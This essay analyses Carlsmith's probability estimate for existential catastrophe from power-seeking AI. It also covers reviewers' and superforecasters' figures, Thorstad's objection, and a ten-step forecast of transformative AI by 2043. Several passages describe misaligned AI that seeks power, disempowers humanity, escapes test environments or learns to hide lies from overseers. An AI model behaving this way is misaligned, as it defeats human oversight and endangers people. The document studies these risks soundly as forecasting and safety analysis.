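Carlsmith also tried drawing each probability at random from a range. This gave a narrower spread of totals, since independent draws are seldom all high or all low. He points out that this method misses some of the correlation between premises. For example, if alignment turned out to be easy, several of his figures might be too high for the same reason. The random draws therefore understate how plausible extreme totals are. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

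Carlsmith tried to adjust his estimate down, though only roughly, for two reasons. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people with whom he discusses AI risk are already worried about it. He would also add the percentage point or two mentioned earlier for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises, including some caused by systems too simple to count as APS. That would bring the estimate to 6% or 7%, a change he considers much smaller than its uncertainty.

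In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't break the change down by premise. Raising the probability of the alignment difficulty premise from 40% to 80% could account for the increase, but so could smaller increases at several steps.

A shorter version of the report became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press collection. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the book's editors, reproduces the chapter's argument in a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The chapter keeps the six conditional premises and the 2070 deadline, and the accompanying overall estimate is again more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith announced his move to the AI company and still put the chance that advanced AI could destroy or disempower humanity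 in double digits. Neither overall figure shows which of his original six probabilities he would now change.

### Fewer steps, and the same steps turned round

Longer chains of premises tend to produce lower estimates, so Carlsmith rewrote the argument in an appendix with only three. The premises are that APS systems become feasible (65%), that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive (35%), and that deployed misaligned systems then disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he again rounds to about 5%.

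Alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 35% because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives. Without them, people would have less reason to deploy a doubtful system. The two figures together imply a probability for alignment difficulty when incentives are weak. Call it x:

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × x = 35%, so x = 15%

The final 20% is less consistent with the six-premise estimate. Every future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three, so the shorter version's total should be at least as high, but it is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the longer version. The discrepancy is probably due to rounding, since changing the 20% to 23% would remove it.

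He also wrote versions phrased as "we avoid it". In the six-step one, there is a 35% chance that APS systems don't become feasible, a 20% chance that incentives are weak if they do, and so on. Humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one step fails, so the total is the sum of the chances that the chain first breaks at each step:

35% + 13% + 31.2% + 7.3% + 8.1% + 0.3% = 94.9%

The agreement between the versions is weak evidence that the framing made no difference. Each probability in the "we avoid it" version is 100% minus the corresponding one in the original, so the two totals had to add up to 100%. Carlsmith says he tried to keep his numbers consistent, had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and doubts the exercise does much to prevent bias. A better test would be to give each version to people who had not seen the others and compare their totals.

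### The premises after 2021

Carlsmith wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and he thought the AI systems of the day lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, and ordinary language models can explain what an agent could do with more money or computing power. The forecasts he cited have also moved. The Metaculus forecast for human-level AI by 2040 rose from the 54% he cited to more than 90% by September 2023. His 65% for feasibility by 2070 now looks too low. His 80% for incentives probably does too, since customers already pay for software that plans.

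Whether today's systems already count as APS is less clear. Carlsmith requires them to beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, and to use their understanding of power when they plan. People can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is planning in his sense. But the bar is low enough that a reader could reasonably treat both premises as settled. Setting them to 100% gives:

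1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%

This would be the right answer for someone who learned only that the two premises were true. Anyone who has watched AI develop since 2021 has learned much more, including when the systems arrived, who built them and how. The 40% for alignment difficulty averages over futures in which APS systems arrive at any time up to 2070, and Carlsmith remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem.

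As an invented example, suppose that early and late arrival were equally likely, and that alignment difficulty had a probability of 50% if the systems came early and 30% if they came late. The average is the original 40%. A forecaster who learns that the systems came early should switch to 50%, which raises the product from 9.9% to 12.4%. Early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 for the later steps to happen.

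Other things forecasters have learned might push the estimate down. If AI improves gradually, people get practice with weak systems before they deal with strong ones. Systems that learn from human writing may also pick up human scruples. And if the first systems to qualify barely do so, they may be much less dangerous than the ones Carlsmith had in mind for the later steps. The 9.9% is therefore a useful calculation, but not an updated estimate.

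Incidents in which AI agents misbehave are relevant to the power-seeking premise, but no known incident has cost anywhere near a trillion dollars. The premise also concerns deployed systems. Carlsmith would call it "unintentional deployment" if an agent escaped from a test environment, broke into another organisation's computers and gained real influence outside. If people caught the agent and shut it down, the escape would be one of his warning shots. Some incidents may not involve misaligned objectives, because a system can do harm by misunderstanding its situation.

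A warning shot could raise or lower the total. It is evidence that current training methods don't reliably prevent power-seeking, which should raise the probability that alignment is difficult. But part of the 35% chance that the world avoids a trillion dollars of damage depends on people seeing such warnings and acting on them. A forecaster may therefore learn more from how developers and governments respond to an incident than from the incident itself.

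Carlsmith gives three reasons not to rely on warnings. Developers might fix the symptom and not the cause, since a system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting what would get them caught, so warnings may become rarer even if the problem is getting worse. And some developers will carry on despite the warnings. He points out that governments have discussed climate change at the highest levels since the late 1960s without solving it.

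### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad restates the six premises without their conditions. This doesn't affect his argument, because he never multiplies probabilities, but anyone who did would need the conditions. The probability of disempowerment by this route is 40% only if the earlier premises hold; without that condition, it is about 5%. Multiplying the six unconditional probabilities, which are the running products in the table, would wrongly give about one in 38,000.

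Dropping the conditions also changes what counts as an objection. If alignment turns out to be easy, the unconditional claim that misaligned systems will seek power on a huge scale is probably false, but Carlsmith's 65% could still be correct because it applies only to futures in which alignment is hard. A critic of that figure has to argue that large-scale power-seeking is unlikely even if the earlier premises are true.

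Thorstad attacks two of the premises, alignment difficulty and power-seeking, by challenging instrumental convergence, the idea that supports both. He accepts that power would help agents achieve many different goals but denies that they will therefore pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For a catastrophe to happen, agents must also want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad calls the claim that they would do this "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and argues that its leading defences fail.

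Carlsmith had considered a similar objection. He says that most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In his view, people seek power when it is easy to get, and it might be easy for a very capable AI to get. The cheque example is compatible with the bank robbery example because picking up the cheque, unlike robbing a bank, doesn't conflict with anything else the person values. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether training will give AI systems scruples that hold when power is easy to take.

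Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. The standard examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Language models understand instructions and morality much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

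The refusal is some evidence that a badly worded instruction won't lead such a model to disaster, but much weaker evidence about what the model would do if it had real power. Carlsmith expected advanced systems to understand what people want but doubted that they would pursue it for its own sake. A system hiding bad objectives would give the same answer as GPT-4o.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that moves between states and earns a reward in each. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the agent does better under most shuffles by avoiding shutdown, because it can reach more states if it stays on. Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but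 never leave. By the same reasoning, the agent now does better under most shuffles by entering the harmless network.

If the theorem predicts how real agents behave, designers can easily make them safe. But if a clever agent would recognise that counting sheep for ever is much the same as being shut down, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. He adds that nobody acquires values by shuffling. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and this preference isn't a matter of luck just because he could commit many other crimes.

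This is a good objection to the theorem, but it has little effect on Carlsmith's 5% estimate, because he relies on an informal argument about what planning agents have reason to do and cites Turner's work only as a formal version of something similar. The challenge to instrumental convergence itself matters more, and Carlsmith names instrumental convergence as one of the places where his reasoning is most likely to mislead.

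Even so, Carlsmith's argument relies on a weaker claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which Thorstad defines as a claim about a wide range of intelligent agents. Carlsmith needs only some of the deployed systems to seek power on a large scale. No single system has to aim to rule the world, because humanity could lose power to many systems that each take a little. Thorstad gives no probabilities of his own. If his arguments persuaded someone to halve Carlsmith's figures for both alignment difficulty and power-seeking, the product would fall to 1.3%, close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

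## Other people's numbers for the same six steps

Two groups have publicly given their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. Open Philanthropy, where he worked at the time, asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review a draft of his report. It later paid for a second set of reviews by superforecasters, people selected for their exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

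### The commissioned reviewers

Twelve reviewers from the first group let Open Philanthropy publish their probabilities. Their totals for catastrophe by 2070 range from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. Seven are below Carlsmith's 5% and five are above it. The table shows some of them, with the product of each reviewer's probabilities for the premises beside the reviewer's stated total.

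| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
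| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

(Wallace's product treats the last premise as certain.)

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, expected APS systems to take longer to arrive. He also thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily, unless capabilities jumped suddenly or many systems worked together to deceive people over a long period. He expected power to be spread among many actors, and he thought defenders could improve cybersecurity, control computing hardware and get help from AI. If correction did fail, he put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 50%, because the systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong and might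 be better than ours.

Christian Tarsney, a philosopher, was somewhat more hopeful than Carlsmith that the world would avoid a trillion dollars of damage. He also thought that in some futures where humanity loses power, perhaps it should have handed that power over anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond to the danger, and saw many ways it might never get a suitable warning shot. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, accepted Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility but gave higher figures for the next four premises.

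The highest total came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about this risk. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he used the three-premise version and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining 23% is the chance that humanity has more time than he expects. He thought 77% was probably too low, partly because he had given the numbers quickly and not allowed properly for the multiple-stage fallacy.

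These reviewers had read Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own, and some seem to have started from them. Aschenbrenner's figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and power-seeking are the same as Carlsmith's, and four of the twelve reviewers gave the same 80% for incentives. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who was not one of the twelve, writes in the Alignment Newsletter that he assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, and later thought he had set power-seeking too low and should have got about 4%. This is some evidence that readers can reach a total close to Carlsmith's without seeing his numbers first, but Shah is only one person, and he had read the same arguments.

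### Locating a disagreement

Because each total is a product, the ratio between two people's totals is the product of the ratios at each premise. Lifland's 30% is about 58 times Aschenbrenner's 0.5% (before rounding), and that factor breaks down as follows:

| Premise | Lifland | Aschenbrenner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 40% | 1.9 |
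| Power-seeking | 90% | 65% | 1.4 |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |

If Lifland and Aschenbrenner agreed about incentives, Lifland's total would still be 51 times Aschenbrenner's. If they agreed about disempowerment instead, the factor would fall to 14. They should therefore start by discussing disempowerment, which depends on whether people could regain control after misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage.

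The disagreements behind the six ratios are connected, though. Aschenbrenner's 20% for disempowerment applies to the futures he thinks likely if the earlier premises hold. In most of those futures, APS systems probably arrive later than Lifland expects, which would give defenders longer to prepare. If Aschenbrenner came to expect APS systems sooner, he might also raise his figure for disempowerment, in which case some of the factor of 4 would be a disagreement about timing.

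Thorstad's total is about 233,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and the difference is much more concentrated in particular steps. His figure for alignment difficulty is 400 times lower and his figure for disempowerment 80 times lower, a combined factor of 32,000. He thought APS systems more likely to be feasible by 2070 than Carlsmith did. In his review he asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he was sceptical that humanity would lose power permanently. His 2026 paper develops the first objection. If Thorstad is right that the leading defences of instrumental convergence are too weak, that is a reason to lower Carlsmith's 40%, but it doesn't by itself justify 0.1%, which requires near certainty that aligned systems won't be much harder to build.

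Two people can also agree on the total while disagreeing about almost all the steps. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both put the risk at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems very unlikely by 2070, partly because he suspected nobody could build them without also understanding their goals. But if misaligned ones were deployed, he was almost sure they would do enormous damage. The engineer expected the systems to arrive and to be hard to align, but also expected warning shots and feedback to prevent the damage.

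If Wallace, Aschenbrenner and the engineer each learned that APS systems are feasible and changed nothing else, Wallace's product would rise tenfold, to 17%, Aschenbrenner's would rise from 0.5% to 2%, and the engineer's would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%. As with Carlsmith's own chain, the later figures should change too. Still, several of the low totals from this group depended heavily on a forecast that AI would advance slowly, and those totals have aged worse than the engineer's.

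### Kokotajlo's two totals

Ten of the twelve reviewers gave definite figures for at least five of the six premises. For nine of them, multiplying the figures gives the stated total, apart from rounding or differences of less than a percentage point. The exception is Kokotajlo, whose figures multiply to 44% but whose stated total is 65%.

He knew about the difference. In a comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he posted a chart of the forecast implied by multiplying his six numbers and added that his real forecast was somewhat more pessimistic, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. That is, he suspected that going through the premises one at a time had made his numbers too low, and he trusted their product less than his overall judgment.

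The errors he suspected need not have been large. Six equal probabilities are about 87% each if their product is 44%, and about 93% each if it is 65%. If he kept his 77% for feasibility, the other five would need a geometric mean of about 97%, up from 89%, to reach 65%. Few people can tell 89% from 97% when judging an unprecedented event.

The gap may also exist because the two totals cover different events. The product includes only catastrophes in which all six premises hold, but the reviewers did not have to calculate their overall figures from the premises. Lifland gave two totals for this reason, 30% for the six premises and 35–40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. Counting other routes could also explain some of Kokotajlo's extra 21 percentage points, though the reason he gave was the fallacy.

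His 65% is no better established than his 44%. If a direct estimate differs from the product of the step probabilities, at least one of them is wrong or they measure different things. To decide which to change, he would need to find the premise whose probability he no longer believes after fully imagining that the earlier premises are true.

### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, organised the second exercise. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over with a $231,000 contract. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten classed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, reviewed Carlsmith's report. They gave their first estimates in September 2022, working alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the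 forecasters could challenge each other and other superforecasters could join in. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Medians, September 2022 | Medians, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
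| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total given directly | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their May medians gives a 42% chance that APS systems become feasible, that there are strong incentives to build them and that aligned ones are much harder to build, compared with 21% from Carlsmith's figures. After the fourth premise the two are close, with about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage from the superforecasters and 14% from Carlsmith. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the last two premises. Carlsmith's probability of disempowerment given such damage is eight times theirs, and his probability of catastrophe given disempowerment is more than twice theirs.

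The superforecasters' medians suggest they thought aligned AI systems would probably be much harder to build than misaligned ones, but expected humanity to recover even if misaligned systems did enormous damage. Aschenbrenner also expected people to regain control. A reader who saw only the superforecasters' totals might conclude that they thought AI systems would be easy to control.

AI expertise made little difference to the typical total in the first round. The median was about 0.15% for the experts and 0.35% for the non-experts who gave a usable number. The experts' totals ranged from zero to 15%.

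### Three totals from one group

The superforecasters' answers from May 2023 give at least three different totals. Multiplying their median answers for the six premises gives about 0.2%. When asked for the probability that all six premises are true, the group gave a median answer of 1%. A supplementary question assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, and the group gave a 6% chance that humanity will go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI.

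The first two numbers would contradict each other if they came from a single forecaster. The probability that all six premises are true can't exceed the probability that the first five are, and the medians for the first five multiply to only 0.5%. But members of a group have different beliefs, so the product of the group's medians can be far from the median of its members' products.

The product of the median estimates for each step can differ widely from the median of the forecasters' own products. In an invented example with two steps, one forecaster gives 90% and 20%, a second gives 20% and 90%, and a third gives 20% and 20%. The median at each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. If the third forecaster switches to 90% and 90%, the product of the medians rises to 81%, while the median of the products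 stays at 18%.

The product of medians can therefore be too high or too low, and Good Judgment's data show both errors. The product was about three times the median total in September 2022 and a fifth of it in May 2023. Between the two rounds, the risk implied by the premises fell while the forecasters' stated totals rose. To get a group's estimate for the whole chain, it is better to multiply each person's numbers first and then take the median.

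The 6% differs from the 1% mainly because it is the chance of catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, whereas the 1% is the group's direct estimate that all six premises hold by 2070. The group gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, so AGI arrives in time in 400 of 1,000 possible futures, and 6% of those, or 24, end in catastrophe. The 1% implies 10 catastrophes by 2070. Even if all 10 are among the 24, the other 14 could happen after 2070 or by a route that skips one of the premises.

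An extra 130 years is plenty of time for that. The group put AGI at 40% by 2070 but only 12% by 2043, so 28 of the 40 percentage points are for AGI arriving between those years, with less than 27 years left for the rest of Carlsmith's chain. The 24 is also only rough, because the two medians have the problem just described.

The 40% for AGI by 2070 also looks odd beside the 80% for APS systems by the same year. Both estimates can be right, because a system can count as APS by beating the best humans at some set of powerful tasks, while AGI usually means something broader. Carlsmith accepts this but questions whether the definitions differ enough to explain such a large gap.

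Superforecasters have probably brought their AGI forecasts forward since 2023. That year the group gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2100. Linear interpolation between its figures for 2043 and 2070 gives a 30% chance by about 2060, which makes 2060 the median date if AGI arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2047 among superforecasters, on the same condition. The panel and the definition of AGI are different, so the 13-year gap may only partly reflect a change of mind. Moving the 2023 forecasts 13 years earlier would leave much more time before 2070 for the later premises to come true.

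### Multiplied totals and direct totals

Unlike the first group of reviewers, Good Judgment's forecasters were asked whether the product of their six numbers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and if so in which direction. Before asking this, the survey explained that a chain with many premises might push estimates down, because forecasters may fail to assume all the earlier premises or may avoid extreme probabilities.

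In the individual numbers from September 2022, 18 of the 21 forecasters gave a definite overall figure. For 13 of them, that figure matches the product of the probabilities they gave the premises, allowing for rounding. Four gave an overall figure higher than their product, and one gave a lower figure (12%, against a product of 16%).

The 13 matches are weak evidence that splitting the question did no harm. A forecaster can produce a match by multiplying the six numbers, without judging the whole question separately. The nine matches among the commissioned reviewers are weak evidence for the same reason. An estimate that a forecaster made before seeing the premises would be a fairer comparison, and the experiments on splitting questions are meant to provide one.

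The mismatches don't clearly show the multiple-stage fallacy either. One of the four is at least partly an artefact, because that forecaster gave two sets of answers for two definitions of strategic awareness and Carlsmith averaged them. Another forecaster stated a total of 5%, while their premises multiply to 2.8%. The other two mismatches are much larger. One AI expert's premises multiply to 0.007%, but the expert stated a total of 5%, about 700 times higher. Another's multiply to 0.4%, with a stated total of 15%.

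Both forecasters may have misread the later premises and given unconditional probabilities instead of conditional ones. The first gave 7% for power-seeking, 5% for disempowerment and 6% for catastrophe. These are very low for conditional probabilities. The 6% would mean that if misaligned AI permanently took power from nearly everyone, there would be a 94% chance that no existential catastrophe had occurred. As unconditional probabilities, the three figures closely fit a 5% total. The second forecaster's last two figures, 15% and 10%, similarly fit a 15% total.

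Others also seem to have had trouble with the last premise. In September 2022, nine of the superforecasters gave it 95% or more, eight gave it 20% or less, and only four were in between. One of the anonymous commissioned reviewers put it below 0.1%, with a note beside the figure about a possible misinterpretation. Some of these forecasters may have ignored the condition, while others may have thought that a future run by AI could be good. When opinion is this divided, a few people changing their minds can move the median a long way, so its fall from 76.5% to 40% by May 2023 may not reflect a general change of view.

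If some forecasters did ignore the condition, the group's medians for the later premises are too low, and so is the 0.2%. The total of 1% would be less affected, because a forecaster who misreads a premise can still give a sensible estimate of the overall probability. That is a reason to prefer the 1% as a summary of what the group believed.

### Whether to defer to them

Carlsmith lowered his estimate a little in response. The gap was wider than in the table, since his own total was above 10% by then. He had read many of the superforecasters' written arguments, and they hadn't moved him much. He was unsure how far to defer to their numbers without arguments he found persuasive, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a record. He had also already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

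He saw the limits of these reasons. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, lower numbers have to make him less confident, though how much less depends on how strongly he had expected them to be low. He also suspected that much of a good forecaster's skill lies in judging how much weight to give each consideration, which a written review may not show. That weakens his first reason, because superforecasters could be right about disempowerment without being able to persuade him in writing. He had a better reason to ignore them on the last premise, because whether losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question. A record of predicting elections or oil prices is little evidence of good ethical judgment.

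Carlsmith also cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as evidence that superforecasters give lower probabilities than he does even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this separate tournament in 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months, in four stages meant to reward persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

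One participant replied to Carlsmith that most superforecasters in the tournament had not engaged with the arguments in depth, and that there had been barely any debate, at least in the participant's own subgroup. This is a reason not to treat the 0.38% as the result of a long debate, although that subgroup may not have been typical. The criticism applies much less to Good Judgment's numbers, because those superforecasters were reviewing Carlsmith's report itself and many published their reasoning.

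The institute later brought sceptics and people worried about AI together to find out why they still disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the disagreement as smaller over longer periods, which fits the superforecasters' 6% by 2200. The questions most likely to change the worried group's minds concerned alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' top questions concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. In many cases, answering one group's questions would not have persuaded the other.

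## The ten-step case that transformative AI by 2043 is very unlikely

Carlsmith treated the arrival of powerful AI as a single step and argued for it less than for any other. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) split the arrival into ten steps and multiplied their probabilities to get 0.4%. They wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, and their estimate was far below the judges' own range of about 10% to 45%.

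Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had written his doctorate on possible successors to the silicon transistor, and Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK. Neither was sceptical about AI in general, and they gave transformative AI a 41% chance of arriving by 2100.

### What counts as arrival

The contest defined AGI, roughly, as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly every valuable task at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and require it to be in use on a large scale by the start of 2043. They take "human cost" to mean $25 an hour, including computing, a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. This limit is generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less than that.

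The definition is still very demanding. An AI that is as intelligent as any human, advises governments and writes best-selling books doesn't qualify if it costs too much to run. Robots that can do most manual work don't qualify either if they cost more than the low-paid workers they would replace.

The 0.4% is the probability that transformative AI arrives by 2043, and the probability of catastrophe could be higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an AI designing a virus to wipe out humanity would need to do it only once, so its hourly cost wouldn't matter. They set such cases aside and consider AI that does ordinary work in bulk. Carlsmith's APS systems have to meet a much lower standard, so it would be a mistake to replace his 65% for feasibility with 0.4%.

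### The ten steps

| Step (by 2043) | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
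| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the algorithms step at 60%, weighing rapid recent progress against a record of disappointment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten, but seven years later there was a shortage of radiologists. Researchers had mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm but still couldn't make a simulated worm crawl. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also list 31 predictions of self-driving cars going back to 1940, most of which had already failed.

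The learning step requires AGI to learn faster than people do. People learn skilled work through 20 or 30 years of trial and error, and an AI chef that learned to make soufflés one attempt at a time would be no faster, because each soufflé would take just as long to bake. If AGI appeared in the late 2030s and learned like this, it would miss the 2043 deadline by decades. Developers would have to replace slow practice with simulations, huge sets of recordings of people at work, or many copies that learn in parallel and pool the results. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think success is possible but less likely than not.

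They suppose that a robot body lasts 20,000 hours and can cost $10 of the $25 an hour, which allows a price of $200,000. Tesla has talked of selling its humanoid robot for as little as $20,000, so price may not be the obstacle. Building enough robots is harder, because doing about 8% of the world's work with them would take roughly 40 million new ones a year. Tesla needed 13 years to get from its first sports car to a million cars a year.

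The last five steps cover events that could interrupt progress toward transformative AGI. Governments may act once machines can do most people's jobs, and an expensive early AGI may advise humanity to slow down. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could shut down most production of AI chips even if no wider war followed. The calculation for depressions assumes one every 200 years, which gives a 10% chance in 20 years, and assumes that half of these would push transformative AGI past 2043. The resulting chance of derailment is 5%.

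### Why the cost step is only 16%

This step lowers the total more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the human brain as a rough guide to the computing power an AGI would need. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Carlsmith also used, had put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOPS (floating-point operations, or simple calculations, per second) by counting one operation each time a synapse fires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think this is far too low. In one experiment, it took a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single real one, which suggests multiplying the estimate by 1,000. A neuron also computes whether to fire perhaps 100 times a second, even when it stays silent, which multiplies the estimate by another 100. That brings it to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPS.

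An H100, Nvidia's best AI chip in 2023, delivered about 10¹⁵ useful FLOPS and might cost $2.50 an hour to rent in bulk. At that price, a brain's worth of computing would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. The cost would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000 to reach $25 an hour or less.

Chips alone won't provide it. The number of FLOPS per dollar had been rising by about 27% a year, which gives a factor of 38 over 15 years, and the other five of the 20 years would be spent on manufacturing. Electricity is a bigger obstacle. At the upper estimate of the brain's computation, the power for one AGI would cost about $100,000 an hour, and running 100 million of them would take about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are therefore almost certain that if cheap AGI arrives by 2043, it will be because AGI needs far less computation than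 a brain does.

They don't claim to know how much it needs. They divide the possibilities into ten bands, each about ten times the one before, and give each band 10%. Then they combine these with their probabilities for better chips. The part of their grid that matters most looks like this, with the hourly cost worked out from their figures:

| FLOPS needed | Chips 10 times better (50%) | 100 times better (40%) | 1,000 times better (6%) |
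|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less (10%) | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.03 |
| 10¹⁷ (10%) | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| 10¹⁸ (10%) | $250 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 10¹⁹ (10%) | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |

Each cell's probability is the probability of its row multiplied by that of its column, so the top left cell gets 5%. All the cells below $25, including a few with even better chips, add up to 15.6%, which the paper rounds to 16%.

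This total leaves out the cells that come to exactly $25, which have a combined probability of 10%. Counting them as successes would raise the step's probability from 16% to about 26%. Sanders has said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate for the brain by a factor of 10 or 100, which would raise the step's probability by 10 or 20 percentage points. Even the hundredfold cut would raise the final product to only 0.9%.

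The brain is also a doubtful guide to how much computation AI needs. If it performs 10²⁰ FLOPS and driving uses 1% of that, a self-driving car should need about 10¹⁸, but critics put the computers in existing ones closer to 10¹⁴. Sanders replied that those cars still coped badly with unfamiliar cities, odd signs and snow, and that human-like flexibility might take many times more computation. That is possible, but it makes the comparison hard to test, because whenever a computer does a task with little computation, this can be attributed to the narrowness of the task.

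### How they conditioned, and what 10% would take

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a small number. They name two ways such an estimate can go wrong, ignoring alternative paths and using unconditional probabilities, and deny making either mistake. (Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy describes similar errors.) They say they chose steps general enough to cover many designs of AGI, and that several of their probabilities would be quite different without the earlier steps. They expect progress toward transformative AGI to lead people to build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, which raises their probability for production. They also expect it to bring more regulation, more engineered pandemics, and a higher risk of war, because a country that sees a rival about to gain AGI may attack. These risks lower other probabilities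 in the estimate.

They invite readers to substitute their own figures and predict that few will get above 10%, or even 3%, without using probabilities that feel unreasonably high. The arithmetic partly supports this prediction. Raising the cost step to 100% increases the product to only 2.5%, and that is the largest increase possible from changing a single step. Raising the learning step to 100% as well gives 6%, and adding the chips and power step gives 14%.

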